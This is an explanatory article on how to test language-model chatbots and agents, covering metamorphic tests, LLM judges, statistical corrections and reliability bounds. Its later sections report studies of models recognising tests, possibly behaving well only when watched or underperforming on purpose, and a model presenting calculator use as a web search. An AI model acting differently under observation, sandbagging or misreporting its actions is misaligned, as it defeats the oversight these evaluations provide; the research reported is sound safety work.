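*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A second model is therefore a weaker check than a separately written program.

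### Metamorphic testing

A tester can also compare a system with itself. In metamorphic testing, the tester runs an input, changes it in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and runs it again. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, credits the idea to a 1998 report and illustrates it with squaring: a number and its negative must have the same square, whatever that square is. With *f* for the system under test, a metamorphic relation between two inputs has the form

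*R*<sub>in</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) ⇒ *R*<sub>out</sub>(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>)).

If the inputs are related as *R*<sub>in</sub> requires but the outputs break *R*<sub>out</sub>, at least one output is wrong.

Suppose the shop's refund network receives each message together with its date of arrival. Write *r*(*m*, *d*) for the share of the price that the network refunds for message *m* on date *d*. Two relations should hold:

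- If *m*′ says the same as *m* in other words, then *r*(*m*′, *d*) = *r*(*m*, *d*).
- If *d*′ is later than *d*, and the message still refers to the same purchase, then *r*(*m*, *d*′) ≤ *r*(*m*, *d*).

The tester can apply both checks to any number of messages without knowing the right refunds. The first catches a network that treats "it never worked" and "it has never worked" differently. The second can catch the leniency that the network learned from the clerks' December decisions, if the same message gets a refund of half the price in late November and the full price a week later.

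A network can satisfy both relations and still be wrong. Suppose it has learned cut-offs of 45 and 90 days instead of 30 and 60. Rewording a message never changes its answer and a later date never raises the refund, but the network overpays every customer who waits 31 to 45 days or 61 to 90 days. A network that always refunds the full price also satisfies both relations. Two messages with known delays of 31 and 61 days would reveal both errors, so a few exact tests are worth adding.

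Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how well the method works on three models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. They collected 191 relations from earlier papers and implemented 36, including paraphrasing, misspelling and adding an irrelevant sentence. Of 561,267 groups, each consisting of an original input and its altered version or versions, 18% broke their relation. The inputs came from datasets with answer keys, so the researchers could also see whether the original answer was right (the shares are rounded):

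| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The relations therefore flagged only about 27% of the groups with a wrong original answer. A model that misunderstands a question often misunderstands its paraphrase too. But the 11% includes failures on altered inputs that an answer key for the originals could not have revealed.

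The researchers also inspected over 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Many false alarms came from alterations that changed too much, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul". In others, the program that compared answers didn't recognise that two differently worded answers both meant the answer was unknown. The sample gave equal weight to each combination of model, task and relation, so the share of real faults among all violations may differ.

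Randomness also makes test results noisier. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failing groups nine times each. Counting the original run, 28% failed all ten times and 38% failed five times or fewer. They don't consider this a major concern, but a tester should repeat a violation before investigating it.

One way to reduce false alarms is to change the logical form of a question instead of its wording. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) took reasoning problems written both in English and as logical formulas. They rewrote the formulas using rules that preserve meaning, then translated the results back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" became "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". They tested six models on 3,091 pairs of problems covering 20 types of relation. The share of pairs in which a model's answers broke the expected relation ranged from 21% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to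 29% for DeepSeek Reasoner, with GPT-5.2 at 27%. None of these models is current, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

Zhou and colleagues report that only 1.38% of 360 sampled violations were false alarms. But people checked only the 54 that another language model had flagged as doubtful, so any false alarms among the other 306 went uncounted. The researchers also could not set the temperature of the reasoning models, so some of those models' violations may be ordinary variation between runs. Running each unchanged problem twice would have measured that variation. In a further 14% to 22% of pairs, the model got both versions wrong without breaking the relation.

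Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations suited to their own system and to track the violation rate over time. If the rate is normally 18% and rises to 25% after a prompt change, the tester has a reason to investigate, even if many of the individual violations are false alarms.

### A language model as the judge

Relations and properties can't easily express whether a reply is polite and answers the customer's question, so testers often give such replies to another language model with grading instructions. This takes only a prompt and can catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it misses faults that the grading model misjudges.

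Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, argue that the first question about any such verdict is what one would point to in its defence. They reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote a test oracle for software or acted as one, and sorted them by the main source of the oracle's authority:

| Source of authority | Studies | Example for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| A description of what the software should do | 35 | The shop's written rule |
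| The current code or its tests | 17 | What the refund code pays now |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | What the model takes to be a normal refund policy |
| Criteria that a person supplies for the occasion | 7 | A manager's checklist |
| A separate implementation | 5 | Another program that calculates refunds |
| An earlier version | 2 | Last month's chatbot |
| General signs of failure | 0 | A crash or an empty reply |

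A language model that acts as judge can draw on several of these sources, so knowing that a model was the judge isn't enough to decide how far to trust its verdict. A judge with the shop's rule in its prompt and a judge relying on general knowledge of shops may both approve a half refund for the kettle. If the customer complains, the shop can check the first verdict against the rule, but it has nothing comparable to check the second against. Just over half of the studies used no specification.

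Mughal and Bilal present this as an argument about what can be defended, not as a measurement of error rates, and they acknowledge that a defective specification can be worse than a well-tested reference program. Only 13 of the 83 studies planted faults in the software to check whether an oracle detected them. The studies reported oracles that were too loose more often than ones that were too strict (38 against 11).

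LLM judges can agree well with people, but agreement varies with the task and the people's expertise. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judges matched human preferences in over 80% of general chat comparisons. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

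*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, at temperature 1, a judge agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. It concluded that the choice of judge may distort a benchmark more than the randomness of any one judge does.

Judges also have systematic biases. When they compare two answers, they may favour the one that comes first, and a majority vote over repeated runs doesn't remove this bias because every run shares it. Testers can instead measure it by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) does this in a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. Judges can also favour longer answers and text like their own. Some judges give essays lower marks than people do, and a tester who checks only whether the judge ranks the essays in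 the right order would miss this.

A panel of judges from different companies can reduce such biases, but only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as part of reliability and measures it alongside accuracy and bias.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A tester who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct the failure rate it reports. Two numbers are needed. Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the judge marks as failures, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. The reported failures consist of the bad replies it catches and the good ones it wrongly rejects:

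observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity rejects 10% of the chatbot's replies. The corrected estimate of the share of bad replies is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 67 would be bad. The judge would reject 53 of them, along with 47 of the 933 good ones. Nearly half of the rejected replies are therefore good, and the correction can't identify which ones.

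In practice, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For a failure rate *π*, an observed rate *p* on *n* replies, sensitivity *s* estimated from *m*<sub>1</sub> bad replies and specificity *c* from *m*<sub>0</sub> good ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

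[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *π*<sup>2</sup>*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *π*)<sup>2</sup>*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*<sub>0</sub>] / (*s* + *c* − 1)<sup>2</sup>.

With 1,000 replies and 100 human-graded examples of each kind, the standard error in the refund example is about 3 percentage points. Before small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 13%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most replies are good. If people graded 900 good replies instead of 100, the standard error would fall to about 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues propose grading a small pilot sample to decide how many examples of each kind to collect.

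The correction fails when the judge is little better than chance. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is then close to zero, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. Even with a good judge, sampling error can produce impossible values. In the refund example, an observed rate of 3% would give a corrected rate of −2.7%, which testers round up to zero.

The correction also fails when the judge's error rates were measured on a different kind of reply. Lee and colleagues show that a change in the proportion of bad replies does no harm, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether a reply is right. But suppose the shop tries a second chatbot that writes longer replies, and the judge's specificity on those is only 90%. If the second chatbot also fails 6.7% of the time, the judge will report a failure rate of 14.7%. Correcting this with the error rates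 measured on the first chatbot gives 12.9%, so the second chatbot seems to fail almost twice as often as the first.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found differences large enough to cause this on real questions. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. In one of the case study's two subjects, applying the judge's error rates for one model to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each model before comparing them.

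A method called PPI++ is less fragile. It starts from the failure rate that people found in a sample of the model's own replies, then adjusts it by

*λ* × (judge's failure rate on all replies − judge's failure rate on the sample).

The weight *λ* is chosen to reduce the variance. If the judge is useless, *λ* can fall to zero, leaving only the human estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ held up much better with weak judges. However, it generally needs new human grades for every model.

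### Errors in the answer key

Both corrections treat people's grades as the truth, and so does any benchmark with an answer key. Published keys contain mistakes, just as the clerks' labels did. *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (Liem and Panichella, 2020) used differential testing to look for label errors in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Four well-known image classifiers were run on 50,000 pictures. For 2,269 of them (4.5%), no classifier had the official label among its top five guesses.

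When four good classifiers all reject a label, the label may be wrong. ImageNet gives each picture one label even if it shows several objects, and has separate labels for "laptop" and "notebook". But the four classifiers were trained on the same data and could all make the same mistake, so a person still has to look at the doubtful pictures.

Checks on final states also need an answer key, because someone has to write down the right final state. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. If the errors made correct behaviour count as a failure in all 24 tasks, an agent that did everything right would score 52%.

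## How much a finite number of tests can show

Even if the shop's answer key and oracle are never wrong, a tester sees only a sample of the chatbot's replies and has to infer the rest. If the sample is random, a short calculation gives the lowest failure rate that the results can support. That rate is low enough to be useful for refunds, but far too high for an airliner's flight controls.

### What 300 clean runs support

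A system's operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A tester can sample from this profile by drawing past user messages at random, so common questions appear often in the tests and unusual ones rarely.

Suppose the chatbot fails on a share *p* of such messages. It then passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean runs, the tester sets this probability to 5% and solves for *p*:

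(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean runs, the tester can report with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails on less than 1% of messages. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. If one of *n* runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the claim of less than 1% takes about 470 runs.

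95% confidence in a claim is not a 95% probability that the claim is true, as Bertolino and Strigini showed with their 10,000 imaginary programs. The claim may also be too weak for the shop. With 10,000 messages a month, a failure rate just under 1% means almost 100 wrong refunds.

The runs have to be independent. Sending one message 300 times to a deterministic server amounts to a single test, and 300 rewordings of ten messages give far less evidence than 300 separate messages. Developers who fix the chatbot after a failure need to test it on a fresh sample. A clean result on the same 300 messages is weak evidence, because they kept working until those messages passed.

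### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for critical equipment on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But by the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support a claim that the equipment meets this requirement.

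In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait for one failure of a system that fails on one 10-hour flight in a billion. The expected wait is 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, but testers of such systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Developers can try to save time with a reliability growth model. They repair a program each time it fails, and the model extrapolates from the improving record to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a small experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.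 Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that often cause failures show up early, which leaves the ones that rarely do. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

They also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect from a system that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. By their calculation, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

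*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in a million of running for another billion. It would have to run for a billion hours without a failure before it had an even chance of running for a billion more.

Strong prior grounds for confidence in a system reduce the testing needed to show that it is highly reliable, but even a good track record rarely provides such grounds. Suppose a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts. For an observer who initially knew nothing about the method, the probability that the eleventh system will also be ultra-reliable is only 11/12, or about 92%. Combining a good record with long testing helps, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it still leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude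 between the reliability shown and the reliability required. Society can then refuse to deploy the system or openly accept a weaker requirement.

Systems that rarely receive an input are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure drops from 1.1 million years to 16 days. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of inputs tested, and computers can now simulate vast numbers of them. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) found that fast simulation had moved the limit without removing it, because the main doubts are then about the test equipment and the oracle. A shop could in principle run 3 billion simulated conversations, but no available judge of chatbot replies is accurate enough to find one failure among them. Littlewood and Strigini also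 objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. How much testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

### Accuracy and consistency

A failure rate doesn't show how the failures are spread over tasks. Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Running each task once gives both a score of about 90%.

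To tell them apart, a tester has to repeat tasks. The measure pass^*k* is the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* of *k* independent attempts at a task. With *p<sub>t</sub>* for the success rate on task *t*, and *T* tasks,

pass^*k* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *p<sub>t</sub>*<sup>*k*</sup>.

For eight attempts, the erratic agent's pass^*k* is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%, and the steady agent's is still 90%. The erratic agent ranks higher on pass@*k*, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, with almost 100% to the steady agent's 90%. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code and keep one that passes the tests. If a shop pays every refund its agent approves, pass^*k* is the more relevant measure.

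The true success rates are unknown, so testers estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *K* runs on a task, the estimate is the share of all sets of *k* runs from those *K* that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Estimating pass^8 this way takes at least eight runs per task.

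Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a score that does not depend on a choice of *k*:

consistency = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (2*p<sub>t</sub>* − 1)<sup>2</sup>.

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it has a 50% chance of success. The erratic agent scores 0.64 and the steady agent 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. With few runs, the score also comes out too high, because the agent will succeed or fail in all five runs of some tasks by chance. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, five runs per task would give an average score of 0.2 instead of the true 0.

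The steady agent is easier to use safely. Once the shop knows which kind of task the agent always fails, it can send those tasks to a clerk. The erratic agent could fail on any task, so the shop can't tell which ones to send.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 problems for a general assistant with access to the web and files, and from the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench with no known errors in their answer key. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where a model allowed it, so any remaining variation came from causes such as rounding and server load.

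The researchers then tested the agents under three kinds of change. GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. Software injected technical faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%. The researchers also changed the agents' surroundings in ways that should not matter, such as renaming fields or writing dates differently. For each kind of change, the robustness score is the accuracy under the change divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1.

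Each agent also reported how confident it was in its answer. The study calls good self-assessment "predictability", which is different from similar inputs giving similar outputs. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency also covers the agent's sequence of actions and its use of resources.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to choose the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order.

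Rewording the instructions hurt models more than technical faults did. Most models recovered well from failed tool calls and changed formats, but some lost much of their accuracy when the same request was phrased differently, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves less room for misunderstanding because only a narrow set of tool calls is valid. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

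Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers think larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The scoring method may also explain part of the effect, because a weak model that fails a hard task on all five attempts gets a perfect consistency score for it.

Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, and they broke rules less often. On GAIA, however, their stated confidence became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A user who sees "80% confident" on every answer may know roughly how many are right, but not which ones to check.

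Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each model ran with only one scaffold, the software that connects it to its tools. A language model judged the rule violations. Running at temperature 0 may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings people use. The makers of the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, have since replaced them, so the results may not describe current models.

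An agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, so one could object that agents will become reliable simply as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from on realistic tasks. The formula shows how much consistency a lower accuracy guarantees. For a given accuracy *a*, consistency is lowest when every task has the same success rate, so it can't fall below (2*a* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. At 70% accuracy it can be anywhere from 0.16 to 1, so it still needs to be measured. At 99% it is at least 0.96. The objection is therefore right about consistency on tasks that agents have nearly mastered. It is weaker for robustness, because high accuracy on the original wording of a task doesn't limit failures with other wordings in this way.

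### Deciding whether a new version is worse

Suppose the shop tests an old and a new version of its chatbot on the same 1,000 messages. The old version gets 920 right and the new one 900. The difference could be chance. If the tester treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08/1000 + 0.90 × 0.10/1000) = 1.3 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −4.5 to +0.5 points, so the new version may or may not be worse.

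This calculation wastes information, because both versions answered the same messages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing them message by message, which is called a paired comparison. Suppose these are the results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 884 | 36 |
| Old version wrong | 16 | 64 |

The 948 messages on which the versions did equally well contribute no difference. On the rest, the new version lost 36 and gained 16. Write *d<sub>i</sub>* for the change on message *i*, which is −1, 0 or +1. The standard error is √(Var(*d*)/*n*), or

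√((0.052 − 0.02<sup>2</sup>)/1000) = 0.72 percentage points,

where 0.052 is the share of messages on which the versions differed and 0.02 is the size of the average change. The interval now runs from −3.4 to −0.6, so the tester has good evidence that the new version is worse. Pairing helps because the two versions mostly find the same messages hard.

But the calculation assumes that the 1,000 messages are unrelated. Suppose they are really 250 customer problems, each written in four ways, and that all four wordings of a problem always gave the same result. Then nine problems got worse and four got better, which could easily happen by chance. Miller's correction is to add up the deviations within each group *c* of related questions before squaring them:

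standard error = (1/*n*) √(Σ<sub>*c*</sub> (Σ<sub>*i* in *c*</sub> (*d<sub>i</sub>* − *d̄*))<sup>2</sup>),

where *d̄* is the average change. In this example, it doubles the standard error to 1.44 points. The interval becomes −4.8 to +0.8, and the evidence that the new version is worse is no longer convincing.

In practice, related questions usually agree only partly, so the correction is often smaller. Miller measured it for Anthropic models' scores on public tests. The correction raised the standard error by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. It raised the standard error by 88% on a mathematics test that asks the same 250 problems in ten languages, and tripled it on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

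Many published comparisons omit these steps. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for paired and grouped comparisons, researchers have mostly reported scores without error bars. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise, unless the model will also be used at that setting. In one example, a model takes a true-or-false test on which its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of the scores is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from sampling and 1/12 from differences between the questions. Averaging several answers per question shrinks the sampling part. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either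 always right or always wrong, so the variance is still 1/4, but repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the new version is safe to release. In the example with related messages, the interval runs from −4.8 to +0.8, so a serious loss is still possible. The shop should decide in advance how large a loss it can tolerate. If the limit is one point, it should release the new version only if the whole interval is above −1. If the versions disagree on about 5% of messages, the shop needs about 2,000 unrelated messages to get an interval that extends one point either side of the estimate.

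### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A thousand passed tests can't show whether a failure happens once in 10,000 messages or never. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. Their measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to a particular query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying.

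Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. To estimate *Q*(*n*), the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, they convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the ten highest scores in the sample against the logarithm of how rare they are. If the points lie on a straight line, extending it gives *Q*(*n*) for *n* larger than the sample.

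A straight line on this plot means that ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10<sup>−4</sup>, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10<sup>−3</sup>. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If this continues, it will be 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the worst test query.

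Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast, with an average error of 0.05, the highest probability that a system prompt for an ordinary job, such as a health assistant, would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

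The forecasts depend on the extremes continuing along the same line. That line is fitted to only ten points, so an unusual sample can tilt it considerably. The method also works only when failures come in degrees. The forgotten promotion in the refund code affects only day 47, so tests on other days would give no hint of it. The method could miss a similar hidden trigger in a language model for the same reason. The largest deployments in the study were about 1,000 times the size of the sample, while a popular model receives billions of queries a day.

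Later work applies the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, in other ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate the chance that the worst of *n* new queries exceeds a given risk. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of estimation from searching for failures directly. A search can find a message that makes a model fail badly, but it doesn't show how often customers will send similar messages.

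### When use differs from the tests

Every number so far holds only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software has no reliability apart from its environment, and gave the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. If the shop tests its chatbot on messages from spring and then starts selling furniture, the 3/*n* bound applies only to the kinds of messages it received in spring. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore define a reliability claim by what counts as a failure, the conditions of use and the evidence.

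Failure rates can shift even while the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several versions of GPT-5. The typical variation while one version was in use was larger than the typical change from one version to the next. Some of the variation within a version came from updates to the system prompt and other adjustments, so users don't account for all of it.

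An adversary deliberately breaks the assumption. Suppose the chatbot wrongly pays out on one message in 1,000. An honest customer will rarely send such a message, but a fraudster can keep trying. By the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* bound, about 3,000 random attempts give a 95% chance of success, and someone who learns from each reply may need far fewer. Once the fraudster finds a message that works, they can send it every day or publish it, and the failure rate in the tests then no longer predicts the rate in use. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover only adversaries who don't adapt their queries to the model's replies.

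### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also fail to represent real use because the model detects the difference. Its behaviour would then depend on whether it classifies a conversation as a test. Testers can't see that classification directly, and they would mostly observe how the model behaves when it detects a test.

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts was a test. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In a 2025 study that Li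 and colleagues cite, the best of nine earlier models scored 0.83 on a different collection of transcripts.

A score for how realistic a test looks can depend partly on which model wrote the transcript. Every judge model, whichever company made it, rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. In ratings of real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation, enough to change the ranking of the judges.

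Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found a much sharper contrast using the company's own data. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of its runs on standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of its real ChatGPT conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. In some of the real conversations it misclassified, users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

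Models also bring up the possibility of a test without being asked. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal values to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

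Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one. A model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. But their paper cites several experiments in which researchers changed how safely models behaved by altering the internal values associated with test awareness. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. It may also deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities.

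Suppose, as a worst case, that a chatbot recognises 98.9% of 300 tests as tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only about three tests then show how it treats real customers. If it passes those too, the exact form of the 3/*n* bound gives a failure rate of up to 63% with real customers, whereas a tester counting all 300 would have reported less than 1%.

### Tests made from real conversations

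Williams and colleagues reduce both problems by building tests from real use. They take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in these simulated conversations as in real ones, with all three measures of test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

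Because the method predicts a rate, the company can check the prediction after release. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Across three releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts.

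For GPT-5.4, however, the predicted rates were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, partly because many hardly changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked.

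Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and databases, and an untested model should not act on real ones. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' replies. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitating model the original code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

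People outside the company can't use its conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When two models were compared, the one with the higher predicted rate misbehaved more in 64% of cases.

Realistic tests still can't reveal failures that don't occur in the sample. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including even one. Oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it afterwards would improve the odds, but only for failures that past conversations can trigger, and a new model with a new tool may fail in other ways.

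## Splitting a long task into small steps and correcting each one

A chatbot that gets 99.9% of refunds right would satisfy most shops, but the same accuracy per step can be too low for a long task. Suppose a shop wants a language model to update its accounts by adding 1,000 transactions, in order, to a running balance. An error in one balance carries over into all later ones. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the final balance is right with probability 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%.

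A better model would improve these odds. Engineers can also divide the task into steps small enough to check and correct before the next one begins. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to get a small model through more than a million dependent steps without a mistake.

### How errors compound

If a model gets each of *s* steps right with probability *p*, it completes all of them with probability *p<sup>s</sup>*. This probability falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) stresses that small gains in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. For example, a rise from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but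 it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same throughout. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

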